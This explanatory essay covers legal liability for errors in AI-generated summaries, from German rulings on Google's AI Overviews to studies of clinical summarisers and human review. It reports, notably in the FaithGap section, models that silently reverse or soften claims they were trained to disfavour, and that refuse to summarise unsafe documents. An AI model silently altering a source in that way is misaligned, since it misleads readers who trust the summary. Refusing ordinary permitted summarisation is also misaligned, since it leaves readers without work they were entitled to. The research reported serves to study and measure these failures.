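The Munich case began with a search for the publisher's name and the German word for "fraud scheme". The AI Overview opened with "yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and advised customers not to pay unjustified demands. Its first source, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher. In LG München I (2026), the court held that the text was Google's own statement because Google's AI had determined the wording and structure, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood in the case as ordinary but the court's theory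 of liability as unusual.

The Munich judges also explained why the rule for search results did not apply. A search engine cannot easily check whether a stranger's website is accurate, but Google could at least have compared its own summary with the pages it had used. If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have no one to sue, because none of the linked websites had made the accusation.

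That last point is a strong argument for holding the maker responsible, because a distortion comes only from the tool. Under the finding-aid view, a complaint goes to whoever keeps the record, but here the record did not contain the error.

Four days later, a Berlin court described the same product in nearly the opposite way. A perfume company had argued that Google infringed its trademarks by listing imitations of its scents. According to LG Berlin II (2026), an attentive user recognises the AI text as a new format for search results, and Google does not steer its content, which depends on what information on other people's websites fits the query.

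The rulings are easier to reconcile than their language suggests. The trademark question is whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, which is narrower than the question of who made a false accusation. The perfume company also objected to Google's mentioning the brands at all, not to any misreporting of the websites. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the two decisions share the principle that a provider loses the special protection for search engines if users would understand the AI text as the provider's own statement.

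But the Berlin court's description of the technology is incomplete. In the Munich case, the model connected the publisher with certain companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection, so at least that part of the text cannot have come from the websites.

In Aachen, a doctor learned on 28 August 2026 that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine, had attributed to him a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that belonged to another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter achieved nothing either. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the court issued an interim injunction on 24 September. The court followed the Munich ruling and added that Google could have found the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

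The judges were optimistic about that method. When someone objects, a model may repeat a false answer or change a correct one, so a person should check the sources too. Still, the doctor had told Google exactly what was wrong, and it is hard to see why he needed a court to get the error corrected.

These orders are narrower than news reports of "liability" may suggest. They require Google to stop making particular statements or face a fine, and they do not compensate anyone. The Munich and Aachen orders are also interim. Google announced in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026).

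### The new EU rules on defective products

Defamation law does not help Mrs K, because it protects reputations and the false summary did not harm hers. Her claim against the maker would be that a defective product injured her.

The European Union revised its product liability directive in 2024 to make such claims easier. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. Older products stay under the old rules, though a major update may bring a summary tool under the new ones. Free, open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

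An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker cannot exclude this liability by contract, and a warning does not by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, and it leaves out much of what a false summary can do.

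| Possible result of a false summary | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Mrs K restarts warfarin and has a serious bleed | Yes, as a personal injury |
| A parent becomes clinically depressed after a false report about them | Possibly, because medically recognised psychological harm counts |
| A benefit claimant loses money because a summary moved a date | No, because the loss is purely financial |
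| A solar company loses customers over a false accusation | No, because only individuals can claim, and only for listed kinds of harm |
| A tool corrupts data in a hospital's chart | No, because the hospital uses the data professionally |

People whose cases fall in the uncovered rows must rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

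Even Mrs K would first face a dispute over whether wrong information can count as a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who did so had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and not a property of the printed paper. The new directive's introductory text likewise states that information is not a product.

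A maker could therefore argue that a wrong date in a summary is only bad information. Mrs K could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the summariser is software and produced the error itself. Her reply is better because the product is meant to condense charts correctly, but the rules are so new that courts have yet to settle the point.

She would then have to show a defect, and one error doesn't prove that a tool is less safe than people may expect. A court would need some idea of a normal error rate, and the maker would hold most of the evidence. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a series with an abnormally high risk of failure, even if nobody had shown that the pacemaker itself was faulty. A patient might similarly argue that a summariser is defective if it reverses instructions much more often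 than comparable tools.

The directive addresses that problem in several steps:

1. Mrs K presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The hospital's note, the summary and her medical records might be sufficient.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, test results and known faults.
3. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
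4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. A bleed is a typical result of restarting warfarin too soon.
5. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The maker can rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that the GP had read the original note and restarted the drug for another reason. Some countries also allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue for a summary tool, since researchers have documented such errors for years.

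The GP's failure to check would not reduce what the maker owes Mrs K. This is the biggest difference from the signer's rule. The maker could try to recover part of the money from the GP or the hospital afterwards, but Mrs K would not have to wait while they argued over it.

"The maker" may also be more than one company, because record-software suppliers often build their summarisers on another company's model. Under the directive, Mrs K could claim from the supplier, and from the company behind the model if the model was a defective component. A hospital that substantially modified the tool could also count as a manufacturer.

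### How the makers reply

One argument against this view is that users set the task, since a search tool responds to the words they enter. Riehl carried on after ChatGPT told him it could not open his link, and a user who ignores a warning like that shares the blame for what follows. That doesn't apply to someone who types an ordinary query. The person searching for the Munich publisher had entered "fraud scheme", but according to the Munich court, Google's own autocomplete had suggested the term.

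Makers also point out that their tools' answers link to sources. OpenAI responded to the BBC's study by saying that ChatGPT helps users find publishers' work through summaries, quotations and clear links. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. They added that an AI Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

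Model makers say that no model is free of errors. Connor reports for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that a Google spokesperson responded to the Munich ruling by saying "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". That may well be true, but if a service gave a billion answers and only one in 10,000 contained a serious error, it would still have produced 100,000 serious errors. This defense is strongest against demands for damages after a single mistake that the company had no reason to expect. It is a poor reason for leaving a known error in place, as Google did with the Aachen doctor.

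The remaining argument is about how liability would affect the tools. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible but, according to the judgment, offered no evidence. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, makes a more modest prediction, that AI search tools will become cautious and leave out businesses that are easy to confuse with others. That would hurt a small firm with a common name. Similarly, a medical tool that did not summarise complicated charts would be missing where doctors most need help.

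But instead of risking a false statement or refusing to answer, a tool can quote the source's exact words or show an ordinary list of links. After the Munich publisher complained, later AI Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google said the old text had disappeared because of an update through machine learning. That suggests the system could tell the two apart, although a similar false text had appeared eight days after the first complaint.

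The company's responsibility therefore depends largely on why models make these changes. Makers have a fair case for limited liability and good warnings if any system that rewords a text will sometimes change what it says. "No model is error-free" is a much weaker excuse if some of the changes result from how companies train their models.

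## Are the changes accidental, or built into the models?

A summary tool that writes 24 May instead of 14 May in one note out of thousands has made a random error, and nobody could have predicted where it would occur. But if the tool regularly turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", its errors go in one direction, probably because of how the company built it.

The case for holding the signer responsible is strongest for accidental errors, which someone can catch only by opening the original note. Errors that consistently lean in one direction strengthen the case against the model's maker, which can find them by testing thousands of summaries and may be able to remove them through training.

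A model's maker can estimate how many summaries will contain a random slip, though not which ones, just as a drug company can know how often a side effect occurs without knowing which patients will have it. A built-in lean can also be easier for the person signing the record to catch, if somebody has warned them about it, because a random slip could be anywhere.

"Built in" is ambiguous too. It may mean that any model that writes word by word will make some errors, which is roughly what makers mean when they say no model is error-free. It may also mean that the errors come from something a company chose and could change, such as the training data, the standing instructions or the rule for selecting notes.

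### How small error rates add up

The formula for the chance of finding an error in a batch of test notes also works for the claims within one summary. If each of n claims independently has a chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured how often GPT-4 hallucinated when writing clinical notes. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from 25 mock consultations between doctors and actors, using 18 different sets of instructions and working steps. Fifty doctors compared the notes with the transcripts, and two doctors checked each sentence. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and judged 84 of these "major", meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

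| Sentences in the note | Chance of at least one hallucination | Chance of at least one major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 20 | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 52% | 28% |

A tool that gets more than 98% of its sentences right can therefore put an error in a quarter of its 20-sentence notes. This calculation counts each sentence as one claim, although many contain several.

It also assumes independence, which Asgari and colleagues' results contradict. In one of the 18 versions, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. That version produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total. The other 17 versions averaged about one hallucination in every three notes. The risk would have been lower than the table suggests for someone using one of the better versions, and much higher for someone using the worst.

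The model was the same throughout, so the instructions made the difference. In another series of prompt versions, the researchers told the model to preserve quantities and include all important negative findings, among other changes, and major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to zero. The researchers had a reason to report good results because the prompts were for their own product. Even so, the experiments show that a company can greatly change an error rate without building a new model. The researchers also set GPT-4 to always choose the most probable next word, so random word choice can explain few of the errors.

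Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which mostly contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. The reversed warfarin instruction in Mrs K's summary was a negation. The researchers stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%). But there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, because omissions were much more common overall.

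### Why published rates differ

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The 1.47% is the share of sentences that Asgari's doctors marked. Counting the share of notes with an error gives a much higher figure for the same tool, as the table above shows.

The measured error rate depends just as much on how strict the reviewers are. In their audit of three AI scribes, Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3% of 565 notes. Software proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of AI models tried to refute each one. When the researchers gave one of these models the same evidence but a more lenient instruction, the share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes counted as containing an error.

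A rate like the one Pieces advertised to hospitals therefore means little unless the company explains what it counted and how strictly. Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the same reviewers apply the same standard to two models, or to a model and a person.

### An evaluation of Epic's chart summaries

The scribes and GPT-4 had only one conversation to condense, but a chart summariser may have hundreds of notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated Epic's summariser in a seven-hospital health system. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

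Yesil Science calls that "cherry-picking", which goes too far. Hospital notes repeat one another, and a short summary of a long stay may not need most of them. But if the only mention of an old drug reaction is in the unused 94%, it is left out because of a selection rule that somebody set, not because of a model error.

The researchers used an AI checker to break the summaries into individual claims and compare them with the record. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary. At that rate, according to the formula, an average summary is almost certain to contain at least one error.

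The figure could be too high. The checker disagreed with physicians on about 3% of the test claims, and if all of those were false alarms, the true rate might be nearer 9%. The test also used only five summaries, too few to show how the checker performs on hundreds of others. The rate probably mixes fabrications with distortions. Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as "fabricated", but a claim with a changed date would also disagree with the record.

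The preprint also has the clearest evidence that chance plays a part. When the tool regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two summaries can include different facts and both be faithful, so this is not an error rate. But whether a doctor learns about a particular fact may depend on which version they open.

### How models compare with doctors and other writers

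Doctors make mistakes in summaries too, so a hospital has to compare the tool with the people whose work it replaces. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports such a comparison from the University of California, San Francisco. A model wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays. 22 senior physicians judged these narratives and the doctors' originals without knowing who had written each one.

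| Average per narrative | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Errors, including omissions | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential for harm, from 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers liked the model's narratives and the doctors' equally well. The model's were more concise and coherent but contained more errors, though a typical one was no more dangerous than a typical error by a doctor. The model wrote the only narrative in the study that could have caused permanent harm.

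A more recent pilot had similar results. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, tried a summary tool built into Epic's software on 100 admissions. Senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in physicians' summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

Outside medicine, Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The texts ranged from science papers to EU laws. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary preferred the human one 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more faithful and informative, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

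These comparisons give makers a partial defence. A hospital that accepts about two errors in a doctor's narrative has little reason to object strongly to three in a model's, particularly if the tool frees the doctor to see patients. But a careless doctor affects only their own patients, while a model that tends to make a certain kind of error will make it at every hospital that uses the model.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

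The errors cluster in parts of a document rather than turning up throughout it, which suggests that they have a common cause. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the notes from 100 emergency visits and told it to add nothing. Reviewers found no errors in 33 of the summaries. Ten contained an inaccuracy, such as a negative examination reported as positive, 42 contained invented information and 47 omitted something relevant.

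The researchers then sorted the inventions by subject. Eleven were appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged, and seven were warnings about when to return to the emergency department. Another 15 filled gaps where software had removed words from the notes to protect patients' privacy. In one of these, the model wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

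Ordinary charts don't have such gaps, so the 42% overstates the problem for a working hospital. The pattern still suggests a cause. Discharge summaries normally end with appointments and warnings, so a model that predicts likely text will tend to produce them even when the patient's note doesn't include them. The scribes behaved similarly. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, and that errors were concentrated in allergies, medication and the patient's identity. Medical notes normally contain all of these. A maker could reduce such errors by letting the tool leave a heading empty.

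Models also make mistakes about timing. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* reports a study at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in which an AI judge gave 23 of 103 summaries less than full marks for faithfulness. When the researchers reviewed those 23 by hand, they found that the main factual problems concerned the timing of events. A chart contains many similar-looking dates for different events, so a model can easily attach a real date to the wrong event.

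Newer models may invent less. In a Stanford pilot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, physicians gave feedback on 100 discharge summaries and reported hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, according to TechTarget. The physicians were doing their ordinary work, so they may have missed errors a hired reviewer would find. If the proportions are right, though, the typical error is now a changed or missing fact rather than an invented one.

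### When the record contradicts the model

The pattern Zahraei and colleagues studied has the clearest link to training. They tested whether models summarise a document less faithfully when those models have learned that its claim is false or harmful.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. Both documents in a pair have the same structure and style, and present their main claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Only the claim differs. One might conclude that a vaccine is safe, and the other that it is dangerous. In the "confirming" document, the claim agrees with what models generally produce when asked about the subject, and in the "opposing" document it does not. A model then summarises both, and another model judges whether each summary reports the claim faithfully. Adding a separate disclaimer still counts as faithful. The main measure is

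FaithGap = faithfulness rate on confirming documents − faithfulness rate on opposing documents.

If a model's errors were accidental, it would make about as many on confirming documents as on opposing ones, and the gap between them would be near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to about 99% of the confirming documents but only 66.7% of the opposing ones. That gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest in the main test, and the smallest was 3.8 points. Every model that had gone through this kind of training had a gap, and larger models usually had larger ones. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 26.1 points with 70 billion.

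The models summarised confirming documents almost perfectly, so they could do the task. The gap nearly disappeared on subjects where models have no firm answer, such as political and moral questions.

**How training widens the gap.** After learning from a huge collection of text, a model is trained further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or software mark the better answer in each pair, and the model learns to give the preferred kind of answer more often. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after each stage in models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. In Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points during preference training. The table shows what happened to Tülu's summaries of documents that made unsafe or offensive claims.

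| What the summary did | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the claim faithfully | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Weakened the claim, for example with "allegedly" | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Reversed the claim without saying so | 6.2% | 46.9% |

After preference training, Tülu's most common response was silent inversion, which gives the reader no hint of the change, unlike a summary that says "the study alleges." The researchers suggest that the training pairs often marked a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer because it repeated the claim.

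They tested this explanation by removing the safety examples from a smaller model's training. Faithfulness on unsafe documents rose by 7.5 points after preference training, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 points to 20.2, so safety examples explain only part of it. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred answer reduced the gap more, from 21.6 points to 10.7.

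That experiment is strong evidence for holding makers responsible for this kind of distortion, because it was cut in half by a change that only a model's trainer can make. Users have a much weaker remedy, which is to instruct the model to be faithful. When the researchers added that instruction, most models improved but five out of fifteen got worse. Google's Gemma 3 12B, one of the five, had often reported a claim faithfully and then added a disclaimer. The instruction banned added opinions, and the model's faithfulness on socially sensitive claims fell by 26.3 points. A hospital that put the same instruction in its summary tool could make the tool less reliable without knowing it.

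The researchers built the opposing documents to contradict what models produce, but most patient charts and court judgments don't argue that vaccines are dangerous. When simply asked to summarize 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, models still misreported between 37% and 46% of them. But silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. Models usually weakened the claim instead. This may be because real posts make their claims less forcefully than the artificial studies did.

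The gap also combines changes that differ greatly in danger. On unsafe documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly by refusing to write a summary (46.6%) and rarely by silent inversion (1.3%). A refusal wastes the reader's time but cannot mislead them about the record.

None of this explains why Mrs K's test moved from 14 May to 24 May, because neither date is more typical than the other. The risk is greater for a record that is unusual and correct. A specialist might deliberately prescribe twice the normal dose, and a model might write the normal dose in its summary. The study didn't test charts, but it included false statements of fact and wrong answers to maths problems. When models had to answer a question about those documents, the average gap was 9.5 points, compared with 30.6 for unsafe claims.

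### Stronger claims and weaker needs

Some biases appear even when models summarize uncontroversial records. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, a study might report that a drug "was effective" in its patients, and the summary might state that the drug "is effective", which turns a result about those patients into a claim about patients in general.

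Most of the models overgeneralised even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for models as for human experts.

These models made claims stronger, whereas Zahraei's models often made real posts weaker. The results are compatible, because models drop qualifications from statements they have learned to treat as true, such as conclusions in a medical journal, and add them to claims they have learned to treat as false. For readers of official guidance, dropped qualifications are probably the more common danger, because guidance usually sounds authoritative and its exceptions ("not for patients with kidney disease") are easy to lose.

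Other differences cannot be seen in any single summary. Sam Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. He then had several models summarise both versions and compared the results.

Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's and played down women's needs more often. In one pair of summaries, the one for "Mr Smith" mentioned a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the one for "Mrs Smith" described her as independent despite her limitations. A council that used these summaries to decide on care might offer Mr Smith more help.

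A social worker who checked Mrs Smith's summary against her file might find nothing false in it. The problem is one of emphasis, and the social worker could see it only by comparing the summary with one for a man whose file was otherwise identical. No such man exists, so it would be unreasonable to expect the person signing the summary to find the problem. The council or the maker could repeat Rickman's test with a few hundred records and a program that swaps names and pronouns. The difference is avoidable, because Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of his measures.

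### What happens after repeated edits

Records often go through a model more than once. A hospital summary becomes part of a GP's letter, and another tool may condense the letter for a specialist. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up over many steps, using a test called DELEGATE-52.

The difficulty is knowing what a correct result would look like after 20 rounds of editing. The researchers got around it by using only tasks that can be undone. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and then merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would end with exactly the accounts it started with. If s is the original document and ŝ is the version that comes back, the score is

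similarity(s, ŝ),

where 1 means that nothing of substance has changed. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 fields of work, so that 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg count as equal but 200 g and 800 g do not.

Each of 19 models did ten such round trips in a row, or 20 editing steps. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ended with scores of 81%, 73% and 72%, so on average they had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content. The average loss across all 19 was about half. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

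Models typically left a document almost untouched for several rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points in one, whereas an even loss would have been about 1.4% per step. These large drops account for about 80% of the total damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly changed it. The best models' errors may therefore be harder to find, because a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing page.

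The timing of these failures looks accidental, since nobody could predict which round would go wrong. But they became more frequent with longer documents, more steps and irrelevant files in the input. A maker or a hospital can control all of these factors, for instance by basing each new summary on the original record instead of the previous summary.

The 25% figure does not apply directly to summaries, because most tools condense a chart once, while the tasks in DELEGATE-52 involved restructuring whole documents. A score of 75% also doesn't mean that a quarter of the sentences are false, because the scoring programs weight some parts of a document more than others.

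### Which findings apply to current models

AI companies replace their models every few months, and much of the best research describes old ones.

| Finding | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|
| 1.47% of sentences hallucinated (Asgari and colleagues) | GPT-4, in a version from June 2023 |
| Invented follow-up appointments (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from June 2023 |
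| More errors than physicians at UCSF | A model available in July 2024 |
| Differences between men and women (Rickman) | Open models from 2019 and 2024 |
| Overgeneralised science (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Ten models available by early 2025 |
| FaithGap (Zahraei and colleagues) | Mostly older open models, plus Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026 |
| Damage from repeated edits (Laban and colleagues) | Models up to GPT-5.4, from March 2026 |
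| Errors in a third of scribes' notes (Fox and colleagues) | Products on sale in June and August 2026 |

The table doesn't include models released in late 2026, so the percentages above may overstate how often current models make mistakes. Ordinary errors have been falling fast. Among Williams's emergency summaries, 36% of those written by GPT-3.5 contained an inaccuracy, compared with 10% of those written by GPT-4. On DELEGATE-52, GPT-4o kept 15% of the content after 20 steps, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 72%.

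Other problems have improved less, or got worse. GPT-4 omitted relevant information almost as often as GPT-3.5 (47% against 50%). Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, and in Zahraei's test the gap mostly grew with a model's size. A more capable model is better at producing the kind of answer its training rewarded. If that training rewarded confident conclusions, or penalised faithful summaries of unwelcome claims, a more capable successor may show the same bias more consistently.

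A hospital that moves to a newer model can reasonably expect fewer invented appointments. It should not assume that the new model will keep the word "possible" in a diagnosis, or describe Mrs Smith's needs as plainly as Mr Smith's, unless someone has tested for it. The model's maker can run those tests before release and retrain the model if the results are bad.

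## Can a reviewer catch a subtle change?

Courts, hospitals and ministries mostly deal with the risk of a changed record by having a person check it. Lawyers must verify what they sign, Ontario relies on doctors to review their scribes' notes, and Home Office caseworkers must read all the evidence. Checking protects people only if it finds the errors. It is also unfair to punish someone for missing an error unless a careful person with the same time and documents would probably have found it.

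### Why a changed fact is harder to see than an invented one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. Diligent reviewers can have it too. Someone who has seen a tool get fifty details right has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and each check that finds nothing makes another seem less worthwhile. William Small, who led NYU Langone's study of AI summaries, told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians need to know both that AI makes errors and that it can convince them an error is correct.

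A reviewer who does not reopen the source can test a sentence only by asking whether it sounds plausible and whether it matches what they remember. Fabrications often fail one of these tests. For example, a doctor will usually notice a false statement that she referred a patient to a cardiologist. A distortion tends to sound plausible because the model has replaced one ordinary detail with another.

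*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an error in a tool that doctors were using. A patient had "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, and the AI summary changed this to "severe". Both words are standard grades of the disease, so the sentence looked normal, but the higher grade could have led a doctor towards the wrong treatment.

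The contrast has exceptions. A tired doctor could easily miss "No masses found", which an Ontario scribe invented, because the phrase is so routine. A specialist in blood clotting would probably question the instruction to restart Mrs K's warfarin, even without seeing the hospital's note.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared two ways of preparing discharge documents for 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Staff assembled the documents for one group from standard templates. For the other group, a model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which clinicians reviewed before signing it off. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts.

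| Error in the model's drafts | Total | Corrected by clinicians | Left in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Expanding an abbreviation involves interpretation. "MS" in a medical note can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a heart valve disease) or morphine sulfate, and a model that spells it out has to choose one. If it chooses wrongly, the result is still a real medical term, correctly spelled, in a place where the reader expects one.

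The samples are small, so allowing for chance, the clinicians' true success rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. But they assume that the errors were independent of one another. If the model kept misreading the same abbreviation, a clinician who missed it once may have missed it every time.

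Review also changed the mix of errors. For each type,

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share caught).

The drafts contained equal numbers of wrongly expanded abbreviations and unsupported additions, but the final versions contained four wrong expansions for every unsupported addition. Anyone who judged the model by the final versions would think it rarely invented anything and mainly struggled with abbreviations.

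The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%). Yesil argues that edit counts do not show which errors the doctors missed. A doctor can rewrite clumsy sentences and leave a wrong diagnosis in place, so a hospital that monitored its staff by counting edits might conclude that review was working when it was not.

Other evidence gives some support to human review. None of the 117 final records for physicians had a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. Perhaps clinicians concentrate on errors that could hurt someone and let trivial ones pass, which would be a sensible use of their time. But 58 drafts are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If one in 20 such records contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. The trial also took place in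 a single hospital and did not follow the children's health after they went home.

### Three minutes of editing at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) shows why errors in a reviewed text don't by themselves prove automation bias. The NYU Langone study used 100 hospital stays, each with two accounts of the patient's treatment, one written by a physician and the other produced by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inside Epic's record software. Ten junior doctors looked through each chart for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each account, without being told who had written it.

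Editors changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, so any errors they found had survived the editing. In 129 of 200 comparisons, the doctors saw no difference in false statements. They judged the physician's version more accurate in 52, usually only slightly, and the model's version more accurate in 19. The doctors also found the model's accounts more complete.

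The junior doctors may have edited the model's drafts less because the drafts needed less work, which is how Small and colleagues mainly interpret it, or because they trusted fluent text too much. We can't tell which from the study because nobody counted the errors before editing. If the model's drafts started with more errors, the editors could have caught the same share in both versions and still left more in the model's. The researchers list automation bias as one possible cause, alongside the prompt, the model's training and the design of the study.

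The time limit probably mattered too. The average AI draft had 282 words and covered a stay of almost six days. Reading it once takes more than a minute, which left less than two minutes for checking and rewriting. The senior doctors blamed many of the errors on awkward language and events in the wrong order. The full notes were too long for the model, so the software had given it summaries of earlier summaries. Newer models can read much more at once and do not need that workaround.

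### Low reported harm at Stanford

The best evidence for relying on reviewers comes from Stanford's pilot of discharge summaries. Every morning for ten weeks in 2025, 11 hospital doctors received a new AI draft for each patient, which they could use, edit or ignore. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the doctors used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. In feedback on 100 drafts, they rated 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm.

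The draft with the moderate rating recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course. The oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated condition. A reader could have thought that the original infection still needed treatment. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk, so even doctors who have found an error may disagree about how much it matters.

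Conditions at Stanford favoured careful review. The model was newer than NYU Langone's, and the tool linked each statement to its source note. The doctors were also responsible for the patients, though they had met some of them only shortly before discharge. They believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most three. The small saving is mildly reassuring, because doctors who pasted in drafts without reading them would probably have saved more time.

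Still, the harm ratings describe drafts before editing, and they came from the doctors using the tool, so they can't reflect errors those doctors didn't notice. The doctors also gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. If they rejected the worst drafts without comment, the ratings are too favourable.

Many of the missing details would have been hard to find by rereading the tool's sources. epocrates reports that some events happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, and that some laboratory results were stored outside the notes. A doctor who compared the draft with those notes would have found nothing wrong unless they knew what had happened to the patient since.

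### What each study could detect

Two experiments suggest that doctors produce better documents by editing a model's draft than by writing alone, and the first also found that their editing improved the draft. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote documents about six invented eye patients. Experts scored each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been written.

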